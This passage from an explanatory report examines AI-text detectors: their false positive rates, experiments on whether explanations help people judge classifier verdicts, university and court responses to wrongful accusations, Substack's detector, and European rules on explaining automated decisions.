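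Pangram made no errors on 1,992 passages, but that result is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 0.15 percent. In another comparison, Jabarian and Imas require false positive rates as low as 1 in 10,000. A detector tested on 1,992 passages can meet that requirement only by making no mistakes, and its true rate could still be many times higher. The company reports a false positive rate of 0.0041 percent for Pangram 4. To rule out a higher rate with the usual 95 percent confidence, an outside auditor would need more than 70,000 human texts, even if the detector made no errors on them.

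Mistakes were more common on very short texts. Among human restaurant reviews of fewer than 50 words, Pangram flagged 2.5 percent and GPTZero flagged 3.3 percent. Jabarian and Imas did not test student essays or report separate results for non-native writers.

### How many flags are wrong

Small differences between false positive rates matter because human texts usually outnumber AI texts. Suppose that a school system checks 105,000 essays, of which people wrote 100,000 and AI wrote 5,000, and that the detector catches 90 percent of the AI essays. These numbers are assumptions for the sake of the example. The detector then flags 4,500 AI essays, and the number of wrong flags depends on its false positive rate:

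| Assumed false positive rate | Human essays flagged | Share of all flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 18% |
| 0.15% | 150 | 3% |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 10 | 0.2% |

If a teacher acted on every flag, almost one in five accusations would be against an innocent student at a false positive rate of 1 percent, and about one in 450 at a rate of 1 in 10,000. Jabarian and Imas's test of Pangram can't distinguish between the last two rows.

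A false positive rate of around 1 in 10,000 seems possible on some kinds of text. The developers of *SnapJudge* (2026), a detector for mathematical writing, set its threshold to give a rate of 0.01 percent. On papers from 2018, 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, it flagged 0.008 percent of the proofs and 0.003 percent of the ordinary prose. The developers ran this test themselves, and it covered only mathematical writing.

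An average false positive rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose that the detector wrongly flags 5 percent of the essays by 10,000 of the students, perhaps because of how they learned English, and 0.01 percent of the essays by the other 90,000. The average false positive rate is about 0.5 percent, but 500 of the 509 wrongly flagged essays are by a tenth of the students.

### Old texts, new texts and altered texts

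To measure false positives, an auditor needs texts that she knows people wrote, and the surest source is writing from before ChatGPT. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) uses application essays from that period and finds that GPTZero and Pangram very rarely labeled them as AI. The rates were much higher if the "mixed" label, meant for partly AI-written texts, also counted as a flag. An institution's error rate therefore depends on both the detector and which labels the institution acts on.

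Old texts may be a poor guide to how people write now. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero flagged no scientific abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Of the abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9 percent and GPTZero 8.9 percent. Most of these flags may be correct, since many scientists now use AI, but some could be mistakes about people who have picked up phrases from AI writing. Nobody can tell from the flag rates how many are mistakes, because there is no reliable record of who wrote the recent abstracts.

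Even with such a record, the auditor would have to decide what counts as a mistake. Pangram flagged between 64 and 80 percent of human-written abstracts that an AI had only lightly edited, and GPTZero flagged between 38 and 49 percent. Those flags are mistakes if the rule allows AI help with wording, but not if it forbids all use of AI.

Tests of deliberately altered AI text disagree sharply. Jabarian and Imas ran their AI passages through StealthGPT, a tool that rewrites text to avoid detection, and found that Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most categories. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, fewer than 4 percent of AI-written abstracts remained detectable after similar rewriting. The two tests were run at different times on different texts, possibly with different versions of the detectors. An auditor who sees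 only scores can't tell which of these differences affected the results, or how well the detectors would handle a new rewriting tool.

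## Experiments on whether explanations help people judge a classifier

An auditor can compare a classifier's scores for thousands of texts, but a teacher or an editor usually has to decide whether to believe a single verdict on a single text. Developers often try to help by adding an explanation, such as highlighted words or written reasons. Researchers test whether this works by showing people verdicts with and without explanations and recording what they decide.

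### Trust and warranted trust

An explanation can raise people's trust in a classifier without making them better at judging it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, 2020) describes trust as the expectation that an AI system will keep to a stated or unstated contract, and distinguishes warranted from unwarranted trust. A teacher's trust in a detector is warranted if it comes from a good record or from something that makes the detector reliable, such as sound reasoning, but not if it comes from a polished display.

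For single verdicts, warranted trust means accepting the correct ones and rejecting the wrong ones. Researchers call the acceptance of wrong verdicts over-reliance. An experiment has to measure both kinds of acceptance, because overall accuracy can hide over-reliance. Suppose that a detector is right about 90 of 100 essays, and that a teacher who rejects a verdict decides the opposite:

| | Correct verdicts accepted (of 90) | Wrong verdicts accepted (of 10) | Teacher's decisions that are right |
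|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 72 | 5 | 77 |
| With explanations | 81 | 8 | 83 |

In this invented case, the explanations make her accept more of the detector's verdicts, both correct and incorrect. Her accuracy rises by 6 points, but she catches two of the detector's ten mistakes instead of five. She would be right 90 times if she accepted every verdict without reading the essays.

### Choosing between classifiers and repairing one

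In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell whether messages from online discussion groups were about atheism or Christianity. It correctly classified about 94 percent of the held-out messages. When they used LIME to explain one of its predictions, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message's header and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were from the atheism group. Removing the headers did not fix the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of people who posted often.

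They made a cleaned version by removing many such words before training, and tested both versions on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects:

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out messages | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

A developer who went by held-out accuracy would have deployed the worse classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, which of the two would do better in the real world. The workers knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. They saw at most six messages and, for each message, at most six important words from each classifier, shown side by side. A program chose the words and messages differently for each of four groups of 100 workers. All four groups were good at picking the better classifier, and workers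 did best when LIME chose the words and the messages covered many different important words.

No group saw the messages without explanations, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations helped. They probably helped a lot, because participants in an earlier study had looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same dataset without noticing the problem. But the two classifiers differed in exactly the way that a list of words can reveal.

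In the next experiment, workers tried to improve the original classifier. Ten workers each looked at explanations for ten messages and marked words that the classifier should not use. The researchers deleted each worker's words and retrained, which gave ten classifiers. Five new workers then repeated the process on each of these, and five more on each of the results, which gave 250 classifiers after three rounds. Each worker took 3.6 minutes per round on average. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers did not know about those pages. When the program chose messages that covered many important words, the three workers behind each final classifier removed about 200 words between them, and at least half of all the workers had marked 174 of these.

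A smaller study used a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted it, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The students saw no explanations of a sound classifier's predictions, so the study can't show whether those would have made them suspicious too.

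### Highlighted words in hotel reviews

The workers in those experiments judged whole classifiers, whereas participants in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) judged one text at a time. They had to decide whether a hotel review was genuine or whether somebody had been paid to invent it. People are bad at this, but a simple classifier that adds up word weights was right 87 percent of the time. Each condition had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each and earned a bonus for correct answers.

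| What participants saw with the review | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The classifier's verdict | 61.9% |
| The verdict and two similar reviews, one genuine and one invented | 69.7% |
| The verdict and the ten most important words, highlighted | 72.5% |
| The verdict and a statement that the classifier is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Highlighting the words raised participants' accuracy by nearly 11 points over showing the verdict alone, mainly because participants followed a classifier that was much more accurate than they were. With the highlighting, they accepted 78.7 percent of the verdicts, and accepting that share at random would have made them right 71.2 percent of the time. The two published figures imply that they accepted about 79 percent of the correct verdicts and 74 percent of the wrong ones, so they could barely tell the two apart.

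Lai and Tan also highlighted words at random. With these random highlights, participants accepted 73.4 percent of the classifier's verdicts, significantly more than when they saw verdicts alone. They accepted even more with the real highlights, so the content of an explanation had some effect, but part of the increase in acceptance came from the mere presence of highlighting.

Participants also accepted more verdicts when the researchers falsely told them the classifier was about 50 percent accurate than when accuracy wasn't mentioned. This effect disappeared when the researchers added that this meant the classifier was correct 5 out of 10 times.

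### When the classifier is no better than its user

If a classifier is much more accurate than people, anything that makes them accept more of its answers will improve their accuracy. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) removed this advantage in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* by choosing examples on which the AI system was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 workers for three tasks. In two of the tasks, workers decided whether beer reviews and book reviews were positive or negative, with help from a fine-tuned RoBERTa model that classified 42 of the 50 reviews correctly. In the third, they answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test, of which the system got 65 percent right. After screening, about 100 workers remained in each condition of each task.

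Some workers had no help. Others saw the system's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. The explanation for a review was usually a set of words that LIME had picked out. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote short arguments as explanations, because no automatic method produced reasonable ones.

On beer reviews, unaided workers were right 82 percent of the time and the classifier 84 percent. Workers who saw the classifier's answer and confidence were right 89 percent of the time, more than either alone. Workers who also saw highlighted words supporting the answer were right 88 percent of the time, which was not a significant difference. None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy on any of the three tasks.

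The averages combine two opposite effects. Explaining the system's answer helped workers when the answer was right, but on beer reviews and logic questions it made them less accurate when the answer was wrong. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations make people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it is correct. That conclusion does not fit the book reviews, where the same kind of explanation raised accuracy on the classifier's mistakes by 5 percent. The researchers suggest that those mistakes were obvious to most people, and that workers who had seen a few learned to ignore the classifier.

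Explanations may have added little to what workers could learn from the confidence scores. In each set of reviews, seven of the classifier's eight mistakes were among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident, so workers could catch most of the mistakes by taking extra care with those reviews. The researchers then highlighted evidence for both labels when confidence was low and only for the chosen label when it was high. Workers agreed less often with the low-confidence answers as a result, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

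The workers still liked the explanations, at least those prepared by a person. Among workers judging beer reviews, 70 percent of those who saw this two-sided display with passages chosen by a researcher rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

### Explaining the verdicts of AI-text detectors

Results from experiments with reviews may not apply to AI-text detectors. People can easily see why "terrible" makes a review negative, but it is much harder to know which words should count as evidence that a machine wrote an essay.

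Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, tested whether explanations help people predict a detector's verdicts. The 36 participants, who all had a background in computer science, first saw some texts with the detector's verdicts and predicted its verdicts on other texts. Then they saw explanations of the verdicts on the first set and predicted the verdicts on the second set again. Each participant saw one of three kinds of explanation. One kind, Anchor, gives rules of the form "if these words occur, the detector will probably say machine".

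| Explanation | Correct predictions before | Correct predictions after | "I understand why the detector decided this" (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | 3.60 |
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | 3.06 |
| Anchor | 69.4% | 69.9% | 2.57 |

The participants who saw LIME's explanations found them the most useful but became significantly worse at predicting the detector's output. The small gains from SHAP and Anchor could easily be due to chance. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that LIME's format was partly responsible, since it showed only ten words while SHAP scored every word in the text. If the groups were equal in size, only 12 people saw each method, so the ranking of the three is uncertain. The mismatch between how useful people found the explanations and how much they helped is more striking, and it is consistent with the ratings from the beer reviews.

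Predicting a detector's verdicts is also different from catching its mistakes. One of the three detectors in the study classified 99 percent of the texts correctly, so a participant who could recognise ChatGPT's writing could predict nearly all of that detector's verdicts without understanding how it worked.

In *ExaGPT*, Koike, Kaneko and colleagues (2025) measured directly whether people could tell a detector's correct verdicts from its wrong ones. Their detector, also called ExaGPT, splits a text into phrases and finds the ten most similar phrases to each one in a collection of human and AI texts. If nine of the ten come from AI texts, the phrase scores 0.9. The detector bases its verdict on the average score of all the phrases, and shows the user the similar phrases and where they came from.

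Four people who worked or studied in language technology judged 96 verdicts from each of four detectors. Half of the verdicts were wrong, so guessing would give 48 correct judgements.

| Evidence shown with the verdict | Correct judgements (of 96) |
|---|---|
| SHAP word scores for a RoBERTa detector | 46 |
| Statistics on how predictable each word is | 55 |
| Phrases shared with a language model's own continuation of the text | 51 |
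| Similar phrases from human and AI texts (ExaGPT) | 59 |

With 96 judgements, chance can easily move a result by five in either direction. ExaGPT's 59 is probably better than guessing, but its lead over the predictability statistics is only four judgements. The four detectors also made different mistakes, and some may be easier to spot than others, whatever evidence people are shown. Koike and colleagues did not test people with only the text and the verdict, so some of the 59 may reflect the participants' own ability to recognise AI writing.

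People vary a lot in their own ability to detect AI-generated text. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) finds that such people detect it accurately themselves. An explanation that helps a novice might not help them, and a study that mixes the two groups could miss the difference.

ExaGPT's evidence is more faithful than word scores often are, because the similar phrases it shows determine the verdict. People who saw this evidence still misjudged more than a third of the verdicts. A faithful explanation shows how the detector reached its verdict, but the reader must also know whether that method is a good one. An unusual human essay may happen to share many phrases with AI texts, and a list of those phrases will then make a wrong verdict look well supported.

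### Written reasons and evidence that people can check

Language models can give reasons in fluent sentences, which are easier to read than word scores and may be more persuasive. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people saw difficult factual questions and a language model's answers. The answers were right or wrong, and came with or without supporting details and with or without links to sources. Supporting details made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links increased reliance on right answers, though by less than the details did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones.

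Only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. People relied less on those answers than on wrong answers without any explanation. A written explanation can therefore help readers notice a mistake if it contains something they can recognise as false.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which participants could open two passages of evidence and then accept or decline a model's verdict. The explanations did not increase over-reliance, and participants often used the passages to see through persuasive but misleading explanations. This fits the conclusion of earlier research, summarised in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), that explanations reduce over-reliance only if they make checking an answer easier or more worthwhile than trusting it.

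Checking is harder when the question is who wrote a text, because a reader can look up a factual claim but usually can't look up whether a student wrote an essay. Creo and Ranganath (2026), in *Show, Don't TELL*, try to address this with TELL, a detector that marks passages and explains why each one suggests a human or an AI. In one example, TELL flags a contradiction in a text that describes a system of two servers and then has one of them act as both server and client. A reader can confirm the contradiction herself, but she still has to decide whether a person could have made the same error.

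Creo and Ranganath report that TELL's explanations beat comments by human experts in 72.3 percent of comparisons. Five language models judged the comparisons on criteria such as concreteness and plausibility. The researchers could not afford a test with people, and they warn that explanations can anchor users to a wrong verdict. During training, another language model rated how credible each explanation was, and TELL learned to write explanations that scored well. In some training examples, it also received the correct label in advance and had to write annotations to match. Both steps could teach it to justify a verdict convincingly, which could mislead readers when the verdict is wrong.

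Other work shows that language models used as detectors can treat technical content as a reason for opposite verdicts. *I know myself better, but not really greatly* (2025) includes a human-written text about quantum entanglement that a model labeled AI-written because of its technical jargon. According to *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026), technical knowledge and detailed examples can lead detectors to label AI texts human. A teacher would probably find either argument reasonable if she saw it alone. The first paper also reports correct verdicts with wrong reasons, some of which cited features the text did not contain. A teacher who catches a false reason therefore can't conclude that the verdict is false.

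### Three different tasks

The LIME paper reported favorable results and later studies reported disappointing ones, perhaps partly because participants had to do different things with the explanations.

To choose between two classifiers, the workers had to notice over several messages that one kept using irrelevant words. They needed no special knowledge to realise that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism. To repair the classifier, they had to recognise the words that should not count. An occasional misleading explanation did little harm, since retraining the classifier and testing it on other data would show whether deleting the words had helped.

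A bad reason is a poor guide to whether a single verdict is correct. Nearly all the training messages containing "Posting" were from the atheism group, so a reader who rejected every verdict that depended on that word would be wrong about most similar messages, even though she was right to distrust the classifier. Conversely, a reader may accept a wrong verdict when the classifier highlights sensible words but misses the sarcasm around them.

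The explanations also have to be faithful to help developers choose or repair a classifier, because a developer who deletes the wrong words will not remove the shortcut. The random highlights in the hotel reviews suggest that an explanation only has to be plausible to persuade someone to accept a verdict. A company could reasonably give word scores to its developers to investigate and withhold them from customers. Schoenegger and colleagues similarly advise against showing untrained users the explanations they tested, but see a use for them in inspecting models and datasets.

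### Short sessions, small bonuses and frequent mistakes

The workers who judged beer and book reviews spent an average of 13 minutes on the experiment. They earned five cents for each correct decision, plus up to a dollar for high accuracy. Jacovi treats the user's vulnerability as a key part of trust, but these workers risked only small payments. The experiments therefore measure how readily people accept a verdict when little depends on it. A teacher who could ruin a student's record might examine an explanation far more carefully, or she might welcome it as a justification for an accusation she already wanted to make. Data from paid workers can't rule out either possibility.

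The workers also learned after every review whether they had been right, so they could discover what kinds of mistakes the classifier made. Teachers who use a detector may never find out whether a flag was correct.

Mistakes were much more common in the experiments than they are with a good detector. The classifiers were wrong about 13 percent of the hotel reviews and 16 percent of the beer and book reviews, and half of the verdicts in the ExaGPT test were wrong by design. Suppose a detector is wrong once in 100 verdicts, and readers with ExaGPT's evidence correctly judge 61.5 percent of both its correct and its wrong verdicts. Of 10,000 verdicts, they would reject about 62 of the 100 wrong ones and about 3,800 of the 9,900 correct ones, so about one rejection in 60 would be justified. Real users would presumably learn to reject fewer verdicts, but they would then miss more mistakes.

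Teachers have information that participants in the detector experiments lacked. They can compare an essay with the student's earlier work, ask to see drafts, or have the student explain an argument in person.

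## How institutions and laws treat classifiers that their makers cannot explain

A teacher can investigate one essay, but her university has to decide whether teachers may use a detector and how much its score may count. Publishers and newsletter platforms face similar decisions. Several European laws entitle people to reasons when software contributes to a decision about them.

### Universities that switched detectors off, and universities that kept them

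Turnitin, whose plagiarism software many universities use, added an AI detector in April 2023. Vanderbilt University in Tennessee had less than a day's notice and at first could not turn the detector off. It disabled the tool that August and explained why in *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023). Turnitin claimed a false positive rate of 1 percent. Vanderbilt had submitted 75,000 papers in 2022, so at that rate the detector could have wrongly flagged about 750 of them. The university also cited evidence of bias against non-native speakers, worried about giving student work to other detector companies, and doubted that software could detect AI writing at all. Finally, it complained that Turnitin said the tool looks for patterns common in AI writing but did not disclose what those patterns are.

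A more accurate detector would answer some of these objections. At the false positive rate Pangram reports for Pangram 4, Vanderbilt could expect about three wrong flags among 75,000 papers. But the privacy problem would remain, and Vanderbilt would still have little idea which students were most at risk.

Vanderbilt still offers no AI detector. According to its *Academic Integrity and Generative AI* page, a detector score alone is not enough to report an undergraduate to the honor council, and the council generally ignores such scores. It compares the work with the student's other work in the course, considers the instructor's analysis, hears from the student and the instructor, and decides whether unauthorised help is more likely than not. Some of this evidence is clearly better than a score, since either side can check whether a cited article exists. But on the same page, Vanderbilt tells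 instructors to treat machine-sounding prose as a possible red flag. An instructor who follows that advice is also classifying text, using patterns she may not be able to name and with an error rate nobody has measured.

Other universities have dropped Turnitin's detector too. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) lists Waterloo in Canada and Curtin in Australia. Australian Catholic University dropped it in March 2025, according to *University wrongly accused students of AI cheating using flawed AI detection software* (Y94, 2025). The university had recorded nearly 6,000 alleged misconduct cases in 2024, about 90 percent of them involving AI. A deputy vice-chancellor called those figures substantially overstated and said that about a quarter of all referrals had been dismissed. The dismissal rate is not the detector's false positive rate, because some cleared students may have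 used AI without leaving enough evidence, and some who were not cleared may have been innocent but unable to show it.

Many universities have kept AI detectors but restricted how staff may use them. SUNY New Paltz's *Faculty* page names Turnitin as the supported tool and warns that no detector is perfectly accurate. Texas State University's *Course AI Usage Statement* does not allow a score to be the only evidence of misconduct, and Lakehead University's *Use of AI Detection Tools in Academic Integrity Investigations* says that scores should at most supplement more reliable evidence. A ban on using a score as the only evidence does not limit how much weight the score gets, so a panel could put 95 percent of its trust in the score and 5 percent in an awkward phrase and still comply.

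### What a judge and an ombudsman objected to

In January 2026, Judge Randy Sue Marber overturned a university's finding against a student that rested largely on an AI detector (*Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, 2026). Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University in New York, had written a history essay with help from a tutor in a university support programme. Turnitin gave the essay an AI score of 100 percent, and his professor gave it a zero and reported him. Newby denied using AI and submitted results from two other detectors his parents had tried, which put the chance of AI writing at 0 percent. The university found him responsible anyway and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. His parents hired a lawyer when they learned that a second offence could mean expulsion, according to CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and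 wins*.

Marber annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record, mainly because of an email from the professor. He had told Newby that he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision, and he encouraged Newby to contest the finding. Marber thought this undermined the accusation, on which everything else depended. She also found that Adelphi had denied Newby an adviser, had failed to consider the other two detectors' results, and had let the same official decide the case and the appeal.

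Marber did not find that Newby wrote without AI, although CBS News reported that the court had. She didn't rule on Turnitin's accuracy either, though Adelphi had called the detector "reliable, accurate and an important tool" in court papers, according to Newsday. A New York judge who reviews a private university's discipline decides only whether the university acted arbitrarily and whether it substantially followed its own rules. A university with the same detector and a fairer procedure might well have won. A little oddly, one of Adelphi's faults was to ignore two more scores that were also unexplained. One detector had given a score of 100 and two had given 0, and nobody involved could say why they disagreed.

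In England and Wales, students who have exhausted their university's procedures can complain to an ombudsman, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). In July 2025 it published six case summaries under the title *AI and academic misconduct*. The OIA upheld two of the complaints, partly upheld one and settled one. It rejected the other two, one from a student who had told examiners about using AI, and one from an MBA student who had relied on a detector to argue that AI had written part of the feedback on a dissertation.

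One of the successful complaints came from a student with autism whose essay a detector had flagged. The same software had flagged an earlier essay, and the university had accepted that the student had not used AI for it. The OIA was satisfied that the panel had looked at the essay itself and not only at the detector's report. It still upheld the complaint, because the panel had not shared some of the essays it used for comparison, had not properly considered the student's plans and notes, and had not given sufficient reasons. When the university reconsidered, it found no misconduct. In another case, a postgraduate student accused over false references had supplied the correct sources and earlier drafts. The university settled after the OIA questioned why it had found this evidence unpersuasive.

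None of these decisions required anyone to explain how a detector works. The OIA's *Casework note* comes closer to requiring this. It says that the university has to prove its case, that the student should see any detector report, and that decision-makers should understand the software's strengths and limitations. It also recommends that universities "clearly set out what aspect of the assessed work led to the suspicion". That is easy when the suspicion came from false references, but a university that relied on a detector's score can name the flagged passage without being able to say what was suspicious about it.

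### A detector that any reader can use

Substack, the newsletter platform, introduced Pangram's detector on 21 July 2026. Readers can scan posts, notes and comments of more than 100 words published after that date (Axios, *Substack bets readers want to pay for content written by humans*, 2026). Only the person who requests a scan sees the result, according to The Next Web's *Substack adds AI detection to fight ‘Claudefishing’*. A Substack spokesperson said in 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a ‘Witch Hunt’* that the company does not penalise AI-assisted writing and that scans do not affect which posts readers discover. Writers can check drafts, add a statement about how they work, disable detection on a post, and report and remove scans they believe are mistaken.

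Substack lets writers remove a scan without proving anything, so it doesn't have to decide appeals over results that come without reasons. But as latetothefuture points out in *Substack's AI Detector Isn't Broken*, readers of a post with detection disabled see the words "AI detection unavailable", which can look like an admission. Substack also can't control what readers do with a result, and a screenshot can damage a writer even if the platform imposes no penalty. DeBoer could answer his accuser because he had twenty years of published work and no employer to worry about, and he doubts that a 22-year-old writer could do the same.

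Writers elsewhere have fewer safeguards. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* describes Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, whose prospective client told her that several detectors had flagged her writing sample. The client hired someone else but told NPR that the detectors' results were not the deciding factor. McGraw now avoids em dashes and certain words, and sometimes leaves out commas to try to seem human. Without knowing why the detectors flagged her sample, she can only guess which habits to change, and some changes may do nothing or even raise her AI score.

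Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, told NPR that suspicion should lead to a rejection, not an accusation. This protects a writer's reputation if a flag is mistaken, but a writer who receives an ordinary rejection won't learn that there was a flag to dispute.

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn personal data into that result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed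 description of every step would be enough, because the customer could not readily understand them. It might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

If the judgment's test were applied to detectors, a full mechanistic account would fail unless somebody put it into words an ordinary person could follow. Reporting the effect of a tested edit would come closer to passing. For example, a company could say that an essay scored 0.97 and would have scored 0.31 without its second and third paragraphs, which it can measure without knowing the mechanism. But a credit file has a limited number of entries, whereas an essay can change in countless ways, and a company could pick the edit that made its verdict look most sensible.

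A flagged student's claim to this right is less certain. The court ruled in 2017 that a candidate's exam answers are personal data, so an essay presumably is too. The right applies mainly to decisions that software makes alone. In another credit case in 2023, the court treated the score itself as such a decision if the business that receives it draws strongly on it. A student could therefore be entitled to an explanation of the detector if the university treats its score as decisive, but probably not if a panel really weighs other evidence.

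Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them and rely on a system from the Act's list of high-risk uses. Among text classifiers, those that filter job applications or grade students' answers are the clearest candidates. The list also includes systems for detecting prohibited behaviour by students "during tests", which may not cover an essay written at home, and it does not include ordinary content moderation. An affected person can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An employer could probably comply by stating the classifier's score, how much it counted, and what else the recruiter considered. An amendment described in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026)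 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

For content moderation, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires a hosting service that removes or demotes a user's post, or suspends the account, to state its reasons. The statement must give the facts the service relied on, the law or rule it believes the user broke and why, and whether it used automated means. If Substack began to demote posts because Pangram flagged them, it would have to give its European writers such a statement, but it would not have to if it only scanned posts without restricting them.

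How far the usual substitutes for a mechanistic account would satisfy these rules is partly a matter of interpretation, but the wording suggests the following:

| Rule | Error rate | List of phrases typical of AI | Attribution scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as the court read it | No, because it describes other people's texts | No, if the phrases did not affect the score | Only if they correctly describe what affected the result |
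| AI Act, Article 86 | Useful, but not enough alone | Not enough alone | Not enough alone, and perhaps unnecessary |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Not enough, though services must publish error indicators in regular reports | No, unless the phrases themselves broke a rule | Probably unnecessary |

Platforms can comply with Article 17 more easily when they use a toxicity classifier than when they use an AI detector. If a platform removes a comment for an insult, the moderator can justify the decision by quoting the insult and the rule against it, whatever made the classifier flag the comment. When an AI detector flags a text, the moderator can rarely find anything comparable in it to quote.

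### Whether to require an explanation before use

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, proposes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that for certain high-stakes decisions nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. She reasons that an explanation that agreed with a black box in every case could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong about some cases. She also denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate. For example, a few rules about age, sex and previous offences predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending and whose workings are secret.

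Rudin's best examples come from tables of data in which every column already has a meaning, and text has no such columns. The detector that Dugan and colleagues rebuilt from named features nearly matched the original on one measure but caught fewer AI texts when both had the same false positive rate. Rudin's proposal, read literally, would therefore allow the original. A university could still sensibly prefer the readable version, because giving students flags they can dispute may justify missing some AI essays.

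Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues instead in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that careful testing of a system's accuracy for a specific task matters more than an explanation. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that harmful treatments have also come from convincing theories. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan adds that people usually want interpretability as a means to another goal, such as detecting discrimination, which they can often reach more directly. Auditors, for example, test for discrimination with matched pairs and group comparisons.

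A detector can measure a trend well even when nobody knows which patterns it relies on. Suppose that it catches 90 percent of AI texts, wrongly flags 1 percent of human ones, and flags 10 percent of a newspaper's articles. The share of AI articles is then about (0.10 − 0.01)/(0.90 − 0.01), or 10.1 percent. If the first two rates hold for that newspaper, the estimate is sound even if nobody knows which articles were wrongly flagged. Requarth (2026), in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, originally argued that detectors were good only for such population studies. He withdrew that claim after independent researchers persuaded him that Pangram is quite accurate on individual texts that are entirely AI-written.

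London's argument is harder to apply to an accusation against one person. Doctors can see whether a patient improves and can stop the treatment, and the patient who bears the risk also stands to benefit. A false accusation harms an innocent student while others benefit, and her university may never discover its mistake. A false positive rate measured on essays in general might also greatly understate the rate for essays like Newby's, written by an autistic student with a tutor's help. London could reply that the university should test the detector on such writers, but the university would not know which groups to test without some idea of the patterns the detector relies on.

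The same case is a problem for Rudin's position. The detectors that wrongly flagged so many essays by non-native speakers used perplexity, a single feature that anyone can understand. Their simplicity made the fault possible to explain afterwards but didn't prevent it. Even from a complete and correct account of a detector, a panel would learn only which properties of the essay raised the score. The panel would still have to decide whether a person might have written an essay with those properties.

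A plagiarism report, unlike an AI detector's result, includes the source, so a reader can compare the two passages. Jonathan Bailey, a plagiarism consultant, made this contrast in The College Fix's *Plagiarism expert warns of AI false positives following Adelphi University lawsuit* and said the main flaw of AI detectors is that they are black boxes. But explaining how a detector works would not produce a source text. The more important difference is that the flagged essay is often the only evidence, so requiring interpretability would help an accused student less than requiring evidence from outside the essay.

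### Safeguards that do not depend on an explanation

A high threshold is the easiest safeguard, but it cannot protect people whose own style gets an extreme score, as Newby's did if he wrote the essay himself. Even a low error rate also adds up over many submissions. Requarth reports a calculation by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, for a student who submits 500 to 1,000 pieces of work over four years. If a detector wrongly flags one piece in 10,000, the chance of at least one wrong flag is 1 − 0.9999^500 to 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 5 to 10 percent. This assumes that errors are random. If they depend on style, fewer students will be flagged, but some will be flagged repeatedly, and a panel may take the repetition as proof.

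Human review helps only if the reviewer has information that the detector lacked, since people readily accept a wrong verdict when it comes with a plausible explanation. Many universities question the student about the work in an oral examination, or viva. In one OIA case, an international student writing in a second language explained during a viva that they had looked up synonyms on Google. The university recorded this as an admission of using AI to translate and paraphrase. The OIA found no such admission in the transcript and criticised the university for not considering whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native speakers. The staff may have taken an innocent answer as an admission because they already believed Turnitin's score.

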